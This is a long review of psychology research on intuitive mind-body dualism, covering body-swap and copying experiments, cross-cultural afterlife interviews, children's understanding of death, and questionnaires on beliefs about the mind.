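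For that reason Cohen, Burdett and colleagues (2011), in *Cross-Cultural Similarities and Differences in Person-Body Reasoning*, used a story that participants were unlikely to have learned from any tradition. They questioned 147 people in an Oxford café and 154 on Marajó Island, at the mouth of the Amazon, where most participants had little or no schooling. Participants were aged 12 to 82. A third of each group imagined leaving their body without dying. The others imagined leaving it and going into a rock or a plant. Everyone then judged whether they could still do or feel each of 51 things, on a six-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes" with a midpoint of 3.5.

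In the condition where people only left their bodies, the Oxford group gave remembering its highest score, 5.24, and knowing 5.06, but gave hunger 2.64 and needing the toilet 2.28. On Marajó, knowing scored 5.24, remembering 4.80 and hunger 3.15. The two groups ranked the 51 items in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.86. Their answers should have diverged or looked random if the story had made no sense to people, or if only those from a culture influenced by Descartes could follow it.

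The groups differed in a way that the averages don't show. Answers on Marajó varied almost as widely as a six-point scale allows, so most people there must have chosen one end or the other. The average of 4.80 for remembering therefore suggests that roughly three-quarters thought they would definitely remember things and a quarter thought they definitely wouldn't. That is a large minority, given that the interviewer had just asked them to suppose that they still existed.

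People in Oxford rated seeing at 5.14 when they imagined having no body, 4.79 when they imagined being in a rock and only 3.71 in a plant, although they would have no eyes in any of the three cases. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people didn't think about the missing eyes until they imagined being in a plant. Oxford's average for all the capacities that had survived leaving the body also fell in the plant case, from 4.73 to 3.89, but the average on Marajó did not change. So the Oxford café customers, who had been taught biology, were more willing than the islanders to accept that the body a mind is in can limit what it does. This fits poorly with the view, common among anthropologists, that dualism is a Western inheritance.

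*Developmental and Cross-Cultural Evidence for Intuitive Dualism* (Chudek, McNamara and colleagues, 2013), a working paper that preceded a 2018 journal article, reports a test of intuitive dualism with no questions about minds. The researchers showed a cartoon to 180 children aged 2 to 10 at a science museum in Vancouver, and to 42 children aged 5 to 13 and 38 adults aged 27 to 79 on Yasawa, a remote Fijian island. The cartoon is about a pentagon called Penny, who really likes cake. In the last scene, a wall blocks her way to the cake, and the gap in it is too small for her. She gives up and stops moving. A small triangle nearby then comes to life, goes through the gap and reaches the cake. The researchers asked each viewer to point to Penny.

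Participants who pointed to the triangle apparently thought Penny had changed bodies. About 10 percent pointed to the triangle when Penny moved away from it before going still and both shapes had eyes throughout. About 70 percent did when she moved towards it and lost her eyes, and the triangle then gained a pair. In an earlier scene with no hint of a switch, 4.4 percent pointed to something other than Penny, which gives a rough rate for mistakes and inattention. In Vancouver, transferring the eyes multiplied the odds of choosing the triangle by about eight, while transferring a bow tie had no detectable effect.

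Older viewers were no more likely to see a switch than younger ones. The Fijians saw more switches than the Canadians overall, and each year of formal schooling lowered a Fijian's odds of seeing one by about 20 percent. Chudek and colleagues conclude that people don't pick up the idea from Western culture.

The Canadian results support the body-switch reading better than the Fijian ones do. A viewer might call the triangle Penny just because it ends up with the cake and Penny likes cake. This can't fully explain the Vancouver results, because the triangle also reached the cake when Penny had moved away from it, and hardly anyone chose it then. But Chudek and colleagues ran only two of their five versions in Fiji, and Penny approached the triangle in both. Moving the eyes made no significant difference there either. The Fijian participants may have thought that Penny's mind had changed bodies,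 or may have chosen the triangle only because it got the cake.

### Memories that stay and memories that go

The copying and moving studies together form a double dissociation, in which two procedures have opposite effects on two kinds of trait. People are more likely to expect a machine-made copy of a body to have the original's limp than the original's memories, but they are more likely to expect a person who leaves her body to keep her memories than her hunger. Knowledge is among the traits they least expect a copied body to have and most expect a departing mind to keep.

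Each result has a simple explanation, but neither explanation fits both. People might think memories are so delicate that any strange procedure would destroy them before it destroyed a limp. But then they should also expect to lose their memories on leaving their bodies, and in Oxford remembering came out ahead of everything else. If people were just generous about mental traits, that would explain the Oxford answers but not the low scores for Bert.

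The two halves of this comparison come from different participants, who judged different lists of traits. Forstmann and Burgmer used physical traits such as scars. Cohen and colleagues left such traits out because asking whether "you" still have hair after leaving your body would have confused participants about who "you" were, so their bodily items were feelings such as hunger and itching. Forstmann and Burgmer's averages also don't show that memory fared worse than fear or skill. A firmer test would have the same participants judge one list of traits in both stories.

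The double dissociation could also arise without any belief in separable minds, if people assign memories to whoever they think is the same individual. Bert is a new hamster, so people would not assign him Jimmy's memories. The person who leaves her body in Cohen's story keeps her memories because the interviewer still calls her "you". On this account, the experimenters' wording largely determines the answers by indicating who is the same individual.

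### Trusting the machine

Participants may also have doubted that the machine made a perfect copy. They gave Bert's physical traits an average score of 5.77, when a perfect copy should have scored 7, and a slight copying error might wipe out a memory while leaving a scar intact. Forstmann and Burgmer therefore looked separately at the 29 people who gave both hamsters the same physical score. These participants still rated Bert's mental traits 1.15 points below Jimmy's, compared with 2.85 points in the full sample. Distrust may therefore account for a good part of the effect, but not all of it.

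The robot is the other control. If people thought that complicated things were hard to copy, or rated any copy lower than its original, they should have rated the copied robot lower on computational traits, as they did the copied scientist on mental ones, but they didn't. In a separate test, 23 percent of people said that such a robot had a mind, against 95 percent for the scientist, so the difference seems to involve minds. But people know from experience that copied files work, and no one has ever copied a memory from one head to another. Someone with no view about whether minds are physical could therefore reasonably be more confident about the robot.

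### Jimmy's sister

Bert has never met Jimmy's sister, so someone could believe that his brain is exactly like Jimmy's and still deny that he remembers her, just as a perfect forgery of a signed letter doesn't carry the author's signature. This objection is strongest for memory and knowledge, the traits on which the double dissociation depends.

This explanation is less convincing for the other mental traits. Bert could be afraid of the intern without having met him. The ratings of the six mental traits were also very closely correlated, so the question about the sister can't have produced the result alone. Some of the physical traits depended on past events too. Jimmy got his scar from an injury that never happened to Bert, yet people were still fairly willing to say that Bert had a scar. They may have meant only that he had a mark that looked like one, but "remembers" is harder to interpret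 that loosely.

To remove the second hamster, Forstmann and Burgmer told 80 people that the machine destroyed Jimmy as it scanned him and built one hamster from new molecules. Mental traits still scored lower, at 5.17 against 6.14. However, participants could still think that Jimmy had died and that the animal in the second box was a replacement.

Forstmann and Burgmer's last study came closest to distinguishing between these explanations. When the machine took Jimmy the hamster apart and rebuilt him from his own molecules, the gap between physical and mental traits shrank from 0.85 points to 0.37. Better copying can't explain this, because using the original molecules raised the mental score even among people who gave Jimmy's physical traits the highest possible score. Forstmann and Burgmer call their participants "essentialistic dualists", who think of the mind as a hidden quality bound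 to the particular matter that makes up an animal.

This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the mind can be separated from the body. If Jimmy's mind goes wherever his molecules go, it travelled down the pipe with his body. That belief conflicts with the idea of a free-floating mind as much as with the scientific view that carbon atoms are interchangeable. However, people would probably give the same answers if they were only asking themselves whether this was still Jimmy. It would help to ask them that directly and see whether the gap disappears among those who say yes.

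### Imagining a separation and believing in one

Cohen's interviewers asked people to imagine that they could still exist after leaving their bodies, so the answers can't show that anyone thinks this is possible. Similarly, a neurologist can keep track of the mother and daughter in a body-swap film without believing that people can swap bodies. Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation. They wanted to know which capacities people tie to the body, and they do not claim that dualism is anyone's default view.

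The cartoon is a better answer to this objection because nobody told the viewers that a mind could move. Some children in Vancouver said, unprompted, that Penny had switched bodies, and the bow tie result shows that moving just any feature to the triangle is not enough to make viewers treat it as Penny. But eyes, unlike bow ties, are part of a body, so a viewer who saw Penny's eyes on the triangle might have concluded that part of Penny had moved there. The comparison in which both shapes kept their own eyes is stronger evidence. Penny's moving closer to the triangle almost tripled the odds that a Canadian child would choose it. The triangle behaved the same way whether or not she approached, so these children seem to have inferred the switch themselves. Most children who saw this version, however, still pointed to the motionless pentagon.

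People can evidently follow a separation of mind and body with little instruction, and they largely agree about what would go where. This agreement about how to sort traits holds in places as different as Oxford and Marajó. There is much less evidence that people think such separations happen. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, in *Intuitive dualism and afterlife beliefs*, found that most answers about people who had died were not dualist across six populations. Berent, in *How to tell a dualist?*, allows that our sense of self may be contradictory. These experiments give some support to that, since people seem to treat a hamster's mind as dependent on its own molecules but a person's mind as able to exist without any.

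The tasks provide much less evidence about self-placement, because most of them concern somebody else. The AIXI-like woman, who reasons like a materialist about everyone but herself, would give an exact copy of Jimmy 7 on every question. A quarter of the people who rated the single rebuilt hamster gave it 7 on every question too. They may also think of their own minds as physical things, but their answers don't show that they do.

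Cohen and colleagues asked people about themselves, but in their story the body goes away, whereas self-placement concerns how a body can affect the thinking of the person who has it. They came closest with the plant, where some of the people in Oxford seem to have expected that being in it would impair their own thinking. A more direct test would put the participant in the copying machine. The experimenter would tell her that it had scrambled the memories of the last three people who used it, and ask how much she would trust her own memories when she came out.

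## Interviews about death and what survives it

Nearly everyone knows of somebody who has died, so questions about death are less hypothetical than questions about a duplicating machine. In the standard interview, a researcher tells a short story in which a character dies, then asks whether she can still be hungry, whether she can see, whether she still knows what her grandson likes to eat, and whether she still loves him. Psychologists call a yes to any of these questions a continuity judgment.

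*Conceptions about the mind-body problem and their relations to afterlife beliefs* used 22 questions, covering biological processes such as eating, bodily feelings such as sleepiness, perception, desires, emotions, and epistemic states such as thinking. A participant who says that a dead woman can't be hungry but still loves her grandson has separated bodily states from mental ones. Many researchers measure intuitive dualism by how much more often participants say that mental states continue after death than that bodily ones do.

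### The mouse and the alligator

The psychologist Jesse Bering did much to establish the task. In *Intuitive Conceptions of Dead Agents' Minds* (2002), he questioned adults about a man who had died in a car accident. According to Shtulman's summary in *Religion as a Testing Ground for Cognitive Science* (2022), people thought the dead kept many of their psychological properties but few of their physiological ones. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the study in 2013.

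Adults have had decades to learn about the afterlife from other people, so Bering and David Bjorklund studied children in *The Natural Emergence of Reasoning About the Afterlife as a Developmental Regularity* (2004). The children watched a puppet show in which an alligator ate a mouse, then answered questions about the dead mouse. Even four- to six-year-olds tended to say that its biological processes had stopped, and six- to eight-year-olds said so more clearly.

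The children's answers about the mouse's mind varied more with age. The youngest were as likely to say that it still felt hungry as that it could still think. The oldest, aged up to 12, were more likely to say that it could still think than that it still felt hungry. When the researchers asked about a wider range of states, older children and adults tended to say that the mouse still had knowledge, emotions and desires, while preschoolers' answers showed no consistent pattern.

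A five-year-old who says that a dead mouse is both hungry and thinking is not a dualist, and she may not yet understand what death involves. The dualist pattern, in which the body stops but the mind continues, appears in older children. Perhaps they always had the intuition, but it only showed once they understood that death stops the body. It may also come from what they were taught, since they had heard about heaven for several more years.

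Bering, Carlos Hernández Blasi and Bjorklund tried to separate these explanations in 2005 by repeating the puppet show in a Catholic school and a secular school in Spain. The Catholic pupils said more often that the mouse's functions continued after it died, but both groups distinguished between bodily and mental states in the same way. Religious teaching therefore seems to make children more likely to say that functions continue, but it doesn't seem to be needed for the distinction. The evidence is limited because children at a secular school in Spain also hear people say that the dead are in heaven.

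### Doctors, priests and tombs

Nobody in the puppet show tells the children where the mouse has gone. Paul Harris and Marta Giménez (2005) told Spanish children two stories about the death of a grandparent, one in which a doctor explained the death and one in which a priest did. Rita Astuti and Harris (2008) also used two stories among the Vezo of Madagascar, whose obligations to their ancestors shape much of their daily life. One story focused on the corpse and the other on the rites that the living perform for the dead.

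*Does the Body Survive Death?* (Watson-Jones, Busch and colleagues, 2016) reports that in both places, after the religious story, people more often said that both bodily and mental processes continued. Vezo aged about eight and over mostly said that death ends everything. But they also said that some mental processes go on, especially when the story was about ancestors, and adults said this more than children did.

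A Vezo woman might wash her father's corpse, sure that he feels nothing, and ask for his blessing later the same day. Watson-Jones and colleagues describe this as two coexisting conceptions of death, one as a biological end and the other as the start of an afterlife. If they are right, an interviewer who asks a single set of questions will find whichever conception the story in the interview has brought to the participant's mind.

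Watson-Jones and colleagues compared 228 people aged 7 to 70, half of them in Austin, Texas, and half on Tanna, an island in Vanuatu. After both a religious and a non-religious story, the Americans said more often that psychological processes continue after death than that biological ones do. After the religious story, the islanders more often said this of biological processes. Many people on Tanna read Christian scripture literally, and the Apostles' Creed promises the resurrection of the body, so the islanders may have been giving the answer their church teaches.

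Ignorance of what happens to a corpse probably does not explain the answers on Tanna. Children there watch pigs and cows being slaughtered at ceremonies, while most people in Austin buy their meat in shops. People can evidently know what death does to a body and still expect the body to work again.

### A difference between traits and a majority for neither

Barrett and colleagues compared six populations, including the Shuar of Ecuador and people in Storozhnitsa in Ukraine. As in earlier studies, participants were more likely to say that knowledge and desires continue after death than that perception and bodily states do. But in every population, most participants gave mostly non-dualist answers.

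These two results can both be true, though they may look contradictory. The following invented answers from 100 people show how. Each person was asked whether a dead man can still be hungry and whether he still loves his wife.

| What the person says | People | "Hunger continues" | "Love continues" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Only love continues | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Both continue | 10 | 10 | 10 |
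| Total | 100 | 10 | 40 |

Four times as many people say that love continues as say that hunger does, and nobody says that only hunger continues. But 60 of the 100 people say that both stop, and 150 of the 200 answers are "stops". The whole difference comes from the 30 people in the second row, who say that only love continues. A researcher who reported only the difference could call this a population of dualists, although 70 of the 100 people draw no distinction between the two states.

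Barrett and colleagues argue from their results for what they call intuitive materialism, the view that people's untaught ways of thinking about minds and death lead them by default to judge that mental states end when the body dies. Bloom had argued for intuitive dualism partly on the ground that people use separate mental systems to understand agents and physical objects. Barrett and colleagues accept that the systems are separate, but think this makes dualism possible without making it the default. Someone may use different abilities to recognise a friend's face and her voice without supposing that they belong to two people. People also usually stop treating a body as an agent once it is dead.

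Shtulman, who also rejects intuitive dualism, overstates the evidence. He writes that the Shuar and the people of Storozhnitsa do not reliably distinguish psychological from physiological properties and say that all of these properties cease at death. In their own summary, Barrett and colleagues accept that the distinction exists and deny only that it amounts to dualism.

The distinction may still reveal something about how people think of minds. *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology* counts it as evidence of a dualist bias, along with people's low ratings for whether knowledge would appear in a copied body. *The illusion of the mind–body divide is attenuated in males* reports that men were less likely than women to expect psychological traits to persist in the afterlife, but more likely to expect epistemic ones to appear in a replica. Religious teaching could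 explain the answers about the afterlife, but not obviously those about replicas.

A majority answering that everything stops at death also doesn't show that people become materialists without being taught. A Ukrainian adult may have learned in a biology lesson that thinking needs a brain, just as a Spanish child may have learned about heaven from her grandmother. Barrett and colleagues' result is strong evidence against the claim that nearly everyone spontaneously treats the dead as still thinking, but weaker evidence about what people would say if nobody had taught them anything.

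### Bill's grandmother in 24 countries

Suzanne Hoogeveen, Michiel van Elk and their collaborators ran by far the largest version of the interview, an online survey of 10,195 adults in 24 countries, reported in *Does She Still Love and Feel Hungry?*. Participants read about a woman who used to walk in the park with her grandson Bill and cook his favourite food. In one version of the story, a doctor tells Bill that she is dead, and in the other, a priest or another religious figure tells him that she is with God. Participants then answered yes or no to six questions. The table gives the percentage who said yes in five of the countries and overall.

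| | Can be hungry | Has a working brain | Hears Bill's voice | Knows his favourite food | Wants to talk to him | Loves him |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2 | 4 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 31 |
| Turkey | 2 | 7 | 17 | 21 | 18 | 28 |
| United States | 4 | 9 | 43 | 50 | 52 | 69 |
| India | 28 | 42 | 52 | 65 | 59 | 73 |
| China | 11 | 27 | 34 | 50 | 63 | 82 |
| All 24 countries | 5 | 11 | 33 | 42 | 42 | 59 |

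Hoogeveen and colleagues classed hunger, the brain and hearing as bodily, and the other three items as mental. On average, people said that 47.4 percent of the mental items continued after death, compared with 16.1 percent of the bodily ones, and the mental figure was higher in every country. But the most common set of answers was that all six had stopped, both overall and in every country except China, India, Japan, Romania and Singapore.

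Thirty-nine percent of participants said that all the states would cease, while 61 percent thought that at least one continued. Complete cessation was the most common response because the other participants were divided among six possible totals of continuing states. Van Elk (2022), in *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs*, mistakenly writes that most people said all the states would cease, and takes this to favour intuitive materialism. Most answers, about 68 percent, were that the state had stopped, which agrees with what Barrett and colleagues found, but most people also said that the grandmother still loved Bill.

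One version of the abstract of *Does she still love and feel hungry?* calls intuitive materialism the cross-cultural norm. The preprint's conclusion that materialist beliefs and beliefs in mental continuity are both widespread fits these figures better.

The questions also differ in whether they mention Bill, which has nothing to do with mind and body. The four that received the most yes answers all mention him, and the two that don't, about hunger and the brain, received the fewest. Participants would produce the same order if they wanted to say that Bill's bond with the dead person had survived. This would also explain why the question about hearing, which needs ears, received three times as many yes answers as the one about a working brain. In most of the countries, people's answers about hearing went together with their answers about the mental states.

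Hoogeveen and colleagues similarly question whether people literally think the grandmother can hear Bill or are expressing a lasting connection. Answering that she no longer loves him also sounds harsh, as if she had stopped caring. They suggest asking whether the dead can still be angry or jealous, or hear the traffic outside. If people said that love continued but jealousy did not, they would probably be thinking more about honouring the dead than about which states need a body.

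Religion affected the answers. The priest's version raised the chance of a yes answer by about 10 percentage points for both bodily and mental states. More religious people gave more continuity judgments, and the gap between mental and bodily states was about 43 points among the most religious participants and 17 among the least. But countries with stronger religious norms did not have larger gaps, and if anything had smaller ones. Asking about religion can miss much of what a culture teaches about the dead. In China, for example, fewer than 20 percent of people have a religious affiliation, but over 70 percent take part in ancestor worship.

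### People who deny an afterlife

If someone who denies an afterlife says that a dead woman still loves her grandson, that is better evidence for an untaught intuition than a churchgoer saying the same. According to Hoogeveen and colleagues, more than half of the people in Bering's 2002 study who denied an afterlife judged that states such as emotion and knowledge continue after death. Among atheists in the 24 countries who denied an afterlife, only 16.9 percent thought that at least one of the six states continued. The later figure is probably the better guide because it comes from a much larger survey, although Bering asked his participants different questions.

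Even the 16.9 percent may include people who were playing along with the story, as someone might say that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street. Hoogeveen and colleagues think this might explain why atheists gave some yes answers after the priest's version.

Hoogeveen and colleagues also compare participants' stated beliefs about the afterlife with their answers about the grandmother. About 19 percent expressed some belief in life after death but said that all her states had stopped, while only about 6 percent denied an afterlife but said that some state continued. The researchers see this as a problem for intuitive dualism, because an untaught intuition should be more common than the doctrines that culture builds on it.

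The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because anyone who scored above the lowest point on a seven-point scale counted as a believer. About 75 percent of the sample did. Roughly 26 percent of these believers said that everything had stopped, and roughly 23 percent of the deniers said that something continued, so the two groups departed from their stated views at similar rates. Belief in an afterlife was more common than continuity judgments, at 75 percent against 61, but a stricter definition of a believer could narrow or reverse that difference.

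### Imagining one's own absence

Bering explains continuity judgments by a limit on imagination. Everyone knows what it is like not to be hungry, or to sit in the dark, but nobody knows what it is like not to think at all, because there would be nobody having the experience. When people consider a dead man's mind, they imagine themselves in his place, and they can imagine being without hunger but not without thoughts. Watson-Jones and colleagues add that we can see that a dead pet's body has stopped working, but we could never see its thoughts, so we don't see them stop.

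If Bering is right, participants' answers depend on inferring from themselves to others. A participant's difficulty in imagining her own absence can affect her judgment about Bill's grandmother only if she uses her own mind as a model of the grandmother's. People would then be generalising from themselves even to the dead, so the interviews would bear on the likeness question as well as on separability.

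Watson-Jones and colleagues predict from the account that dualist answers should appear early, with little cultural learning, and should decline as children come to understand how completely death ends the body's functions. The early appearance is in doubt, since neither the youngest children in the alligator study nor Astuti and Harris's youngest participants distinguished between hunger and thought.

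The evidence that belief in survival after death declines with age is mixed. In the Spanish schools, older children were more likely than younger ones to say that the mouse's functions had ceased, as Bering's account predicts. But among the Vezo, adults were more likely than children to say that some mental processes survive. Older people have learned more about both biology and ancestors, and a mouse probably reminds them of the biology. So the studies may not conflict, but the Vezo result is hard to explain without cultural learning.

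The survey of 24 countries raises a different difficulty. Nobody has experienced being without a working brain, yet 89 percent of people said that the grandmother no longer had one. Bering could reply that people think about brains from the outside, as they think about hearts. But people can also easily imagine lacking the mental states in the survey. Anyone can remember not knowing what a new friend likes to eat, not wanting to talk, or falling out of love. Love is the state people were most likely to say she still had, although many of them must have fallen out of love themselves. None of the six questions was about the end of all experience, which is what nobody can imagine from the inside.

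People can also believe what they cannot imagine. Descartes makes this point in the *Sixth Meditation* with a thousand-sided figure, which he can understand but cannot picture. A patient can't imagine being unconscious under an anaesthetic, but unlike AIXI she can learn from other patients that she will be. At most, Bering's account describes a bias that people can overcome by reasoning about others. If the 39 percent who said that everything had stopped had this bias, they must have overcome it.

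### The dead with bodies

Hodge (2008), in *Descartes' Mistake*, disputes that belief in an afterlife is dualist. If people naturally think of a person as a mind that uses a body, he argues, this should be clearest in how they think about death, and they should picture the dead as minds alone. He finds that they rarely do. Many cultures have buried their dead with food, horses or slaves, which would be useless to a bodiless mind. The dead in myths mostly appear and speak, whereas pure minds might be expected to communicate by thought. Even the ancient Greeks, who burned their dead, described shades that had a size and a location, and that could talk to Odysseus for a while after drinking blood.

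Bloom anticipated part of this objection. He wrote that souls are invisible, so visiting a grave is as close as the living can get to the dead, and that caring for the body shows respect for the soul's most prized possession. Hodge answers that this doesn't explain grave goods, or why people preserve bodies for longer than anyone would visit them. He also finds a contradiction in Bloom's view. Bloom says ghosts are memorable because a person without a body violates common sense, but if people were intuitive dualists, a person without a body would fit common sense.

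The last point is a good one, but the funerals and myths are weaker evidence. Sousa doubted that ideas about the afterlife are as strong evidence as Hodge takes them to be. People learn their funeral customs from one another, and a culture can teach them to expect either a bodiless soul or an embodied one. Grave goods may reflect the family's standing more than its beliefs about what the dead person needed.

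Shtulman supports Hodge with evidence from individuals. When people judge whether a child is the reincarnation of someone who has died, they treat a matching scar or birthmark as better evidence than similar behaviour, even if they don't believe in reincarnation. They also attribute bodily properties to beings that never died. In one comparison, adults in Finland attributed 22 percent of a list of physiological properties to God, compared with 35 percent for adults in the United States and 60 percent for Hindus in India. People may favour physical marks only because a rare mark is less likely than a bad temper to match by chance, but the answers about God are hard to explain if people readily think of minds without bodies.

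Hodge's thesis, *Cognitive Foundations of Afterlife Beliefs* (2010), begins from research suggesting that people naturally believe in survival after death. As Watson-Jones and colleagues summarise his later alternative, people think about absent friends and relatives by picturing them as embodied persons who are somewhere else, and they continue to do so when the absent person is dead. For example, a man whose sister has moved to Lisbon wonders what she would think of his new coat, and he may wonder the same thing after she dies.

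This account partly fits the survey of 24 countries, because people mostly preserved the states that connected the grandmother with Bill. But only 5 percent said she could be hungry, whereas the man in the example would certainly agree that his sister in Lisbon could be. People may picture the grandmother with a face and a voice, but few picture a body that needs food. The islanders of Tanna, who believe in bodily resurrection, come closer to what Hodge describes.

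Hodge's evidence also leaves much of the separability question open. A widow who expects to meet her husband in heaven, looking as he did at forty, imagines him with a body. But his old body is in the churchyard, so unless she expects it to rise again, she must think that he has left it and now has another. She would then believe that a mind can part from its body, but she would not share Descartes's view that it can exist without one.

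### How children learn that they will die

Nearly all these interviews are about somebody else's death. The AIXI-like woman, for example, can be sure that a grandmother's mind has stopped without concluding that her own will stop too. Research on how children come to understand death bears more directly on self-placement, because children have to learn, among other things, that they will die too.

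In a 1984 review, Mark Speece and Sandor Brent divided the concept of death into three components. Irreversibility means that a dead thing cannot come back to life, nonfunctionality means that everything a living body does has stopped, and universality means that all living things die. They concluded that most healthy children in modern industrial societies come to understand all three between the ages of five and seven.

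A child who has grasped only nonfunctionality knows what has happened to the family's cat but needn't expect it to happen to her. If she also grasps universality, that all living things die, she can infer that she will die, since she is a living thing too. To infer this from other people's deaths, she has to count herself as a person like them, as the woman at the party did when she put down the pill.

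It is harder to say whether children usually grasp other people's mortality before their own. Young children who deny that everyone dies sometimes exempt themselves or their families, which suggests that they understand other people's deaths first. But a child who exempts herself need not think she is a different sort of being. If everyone she knows to have died was old, a four-year-old may reasonably conclude that old people die and not apply this to herself. She may stop exempting herself when she realises that she will be old one day. A child who knew she would grow old and still exempted herself would be a better example of someone who sets herself apart from other people. Adults often underestimate their own risks, but few expect never to die.

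In *Learning About Life and Death in Early Childhood* (2003), Virginia Slaughter and Michelle Lyons interviewed preschoolers about the body and about death, then taught some of them how the parts of the body work together to keep a person alive. Afterwards, these children understood death better than children who had not had the lessons. Apparently, a child who learns that the heart and lungs keep people alive can work out for herself why death is final and why the dead don't eat or breathe.

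The untaught preschoolers therefore probably didn't know about death but could have understood it, at least where the body is concerned. It is less clear that children understand that their own thinking will stop too. A child may know that her heart will stop one day and still suppose that she will lie there wondering why it is so dark. An interviewer could test this by repeating the questions about the mouse, but asking her to imagine that she is the one who has died.

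## Questionnaires and reaction-time tests of dualism

An interviewer who asks about a dead grandmother has to infer what people think a mind is from what they say about her love and hunger. Some psychologists have asked more directly, by having people rate statements about minds and brains. Others have tried to get past what people say by timing them as they sort words. People tend to be lukewarm about dualism on questionnaires, but in the sorting task even those who say they reject it pair the mind more easily with smoke than with stone.

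### What people say the mind is

In 1989 the psychologist Keith Stanovich gave American students 27 statements about the mind, some dualist and some physicalist, and combined each student's answers into a single score. Forty-four percent of the students agreed that thought processes cannot be brain processes. Stanovich concluded that popular views of the mind conflicted with scientific ones.

A single score puts dualists at one end and people who think the mind is the brain at the other, with no clear place for anyone else. Forstmann and Burgmer, in *The nature of mind scale (NOMS)*, also object that many of Stanovich's statements mix several positions. For example, a believer in souls could agree with "Minds are inside brains but are not the same as brains," but so could someone who thinks a mind is related to a brain as a dance is to a dancer.

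In *Conceptions about the mind-body problem and their relations to afterlife beliefs*, Tapani Riekki, Marjaana Lindeman and Jari Lipsanen revised the scale to score three views separately. Dualism was the view that the mind is distinct from the brain and independent of it, monism that they are fundamentally the same, and emergentism that the mind differs from the brain but depends on it. Average scores among 850 Finnish volunteers, on a scale from 1 to 5, were 3.34 for emergentism, 3.09 for monism and 2.61 for dualism. The paper's discussion calls monism the least popular view, but dualism had the lowest average.

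Emergentism is easy to mistake for dualism. An emergentist thinks the mind differs from the brain as a traffic jam differs from the cars in it. The jam can creep backwards while every car moves forwards, but it cannot exist without cars. She would answer no to the separability question, because she thinks a mind could not exist without a brain. She might still agree that "the mind and the brain are two separate things", a statement from a 2009 survey by Athena Demertzi and colleagues. A majority of the undergraduates and over a third of the healthcare workers they surveyed took mind and brain to be separate, but some of them may have been emergentists rather than dualists.

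The Finnish volunteers came from student mailing lists and internet message boards, and 38 percent had no religious affiliation, which may have lowered their scores for dualism. Forstmann and Burgmer gave a slightly shortened version of the scale, with answers from 1 to 7, to 206 British students. Emergentism again scored highest (4.60), but this time dualism (4.10) came ahead of monism (3.84). Mild wording may explain part of emergentism's lead, since few people would deny that the mind is in some sense more than brain activity. Among the British students, emergentist and dualist scores also correlated with much the same views on other questions, so both may partly measure a reluctance to say that the mind is nothing but the brain.

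Forstmann and Burgmer's own questionnaire has three statements for each of eight views. They gave it to 1,074 people, nearly all in the United Kingdom, who answered on a scale from 1 to 7.

| View | Roughly what the statements claim | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Interactionism | Mind and body affect each other | 5.00 |
| Non-reductive physicalism | Mental states depend on physical ones but do not reduce to them | 4.33 |
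| Mystical monism | Everything is part of one ultimate reality | 4.31 |
| Neutral monism | A neutral substance underlies both mind and body | 3.94 |
| Substance dualism | The mind is non-physical and can outlive the body | 3.67 |
| Reductive physicalism | The mind is nothing but the brain | 3.45 |
| Panpsychism | Every physical thing is conscious to some degree | 3.28 |
| Idealism | The physical world exists only in the mind | 2.56 |

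The top score for interactionism is compatible with physicalism, because none of the three interactionist statements claims that the mind is non-physical. Philosophers usually count interactionism as a form of substance dualism, and Descartes held it. But a neurologist who thinks that the mind is something the brain does can also agree that mind and body affect each other, because worry raises her pulse and a fever muddles her thoughts. Among the students, agreement with interactionism correlated slightly more strongly with non-reductive physicalism (0.44) than with substance dualism (0.37). On the statements that do describe a separable mind, the average answer was a little below neutral.

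The interactionist score is more informative about self-placement, because people who agree that body and mind affect each other accept that the body can affect thinking. However, the statements are about minds in general, so the AIXI-like woman could agree with them while thinking only of other people.

What people say about the mind also depends partly on their religion. Dualism correlated with religiosity at 0.51 among the Finns, and with private religious practice and belief at about 0.4 in two of the British samples. Stanovich had found no such relationship among his American students, so its strength may depend on the questionnaire's statements or on the country. People filling in a questionnaire, like people answering questions about the dead, can simply report what they have been taught.

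### Which capacities go together

Kara Weisman and her colleagues asked participants simple questions about people, animals and other things, such as whether a beetle gets hungry, remembers things or feels love. They then looked for capacities that participants tended to attribute or deny together. If participants said that a beetle feels hunger and pain but can't remember or reason, and that a robot can remember and reason but feels neither hunger nor pain, then hunger and pain would form one cluster and remembering and reasoning another. The researchers could find such clusters without asking participants for a theory of the mind or how it relates to the body.

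In earlier work with American adults, Weisman found three clusters, which she called body, heart and mind. Hunger fell under body, remembering under mind, and love and other social feelings under heart. If people simply divided a person into a mind and a body, she should have found only two clusters.

According to UMass Amherst, she then led a team of anthropologists and psychologists that questioned 711 adults and 693 children aged 6 to 12 in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu. In all five countries, cognitive abilities formed a separate cluster from bodily sensations among both adults and children. Social and emotional abilities clustered with bodily sensations, with cognitive abilities or on their own, depending on the culture and age group.

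This is good evidence that people in very different societies distinguish thinking from bodily feeling by middle childhood, but much weaker evidence that they think a mind can exist without a body. The imaginary robot remembers without getting hungry, but it has a body, and someone who thinks it can remember may also be sure that crushing it would destroy its memory. Hunger is also a feeling, so people are distinguishing between two kinds of experience, both of which Descartes placed in the mind.

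The number of clusters depends on the questions asked. *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life* asked American adults about infants and children of different ages, and found the familiar split between bodily sensation on one side and cognition and self-control on the other. Participants also separated social connection, such as humour and love, from negative feelings, such as distress and frustration. The Association for Psychological Science's *Across Cultures, People Share Beliefs on How Children's Minds Grow* describes a six-country study in which people had a two-part view of how minds develop, with perception coming early and reflection and evaluation later. All this work finds some division between sensing and thinking, but the grouping of emotions varies.

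### Mind, soul and self

A person can believe that her soul will outlive her brain but her mind will not. In interviews published in 2008, Rebekah Richert and Paul Harris asked adults about the mind and the soul. People generally tied the mind to conception, birth, growth and death, and saw thinking as its function. They tied the soul to the life cycle much less consistently and more often gave it a spiritual role. So someone who tells a researcher that the soul survives death may not mean that memory or reasoning survives with it.

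Several questionnaires combine answers about souls and answers about minds into a single "dualism" score. Demertzi and colleagues used two statements of each kind, and people's answers to the two about souls and survival after death were more closely related to each other than their other answers were. Hodge objected that proponents of folk dualism treat mind and soul as the same thing, and the interviews support his objection.

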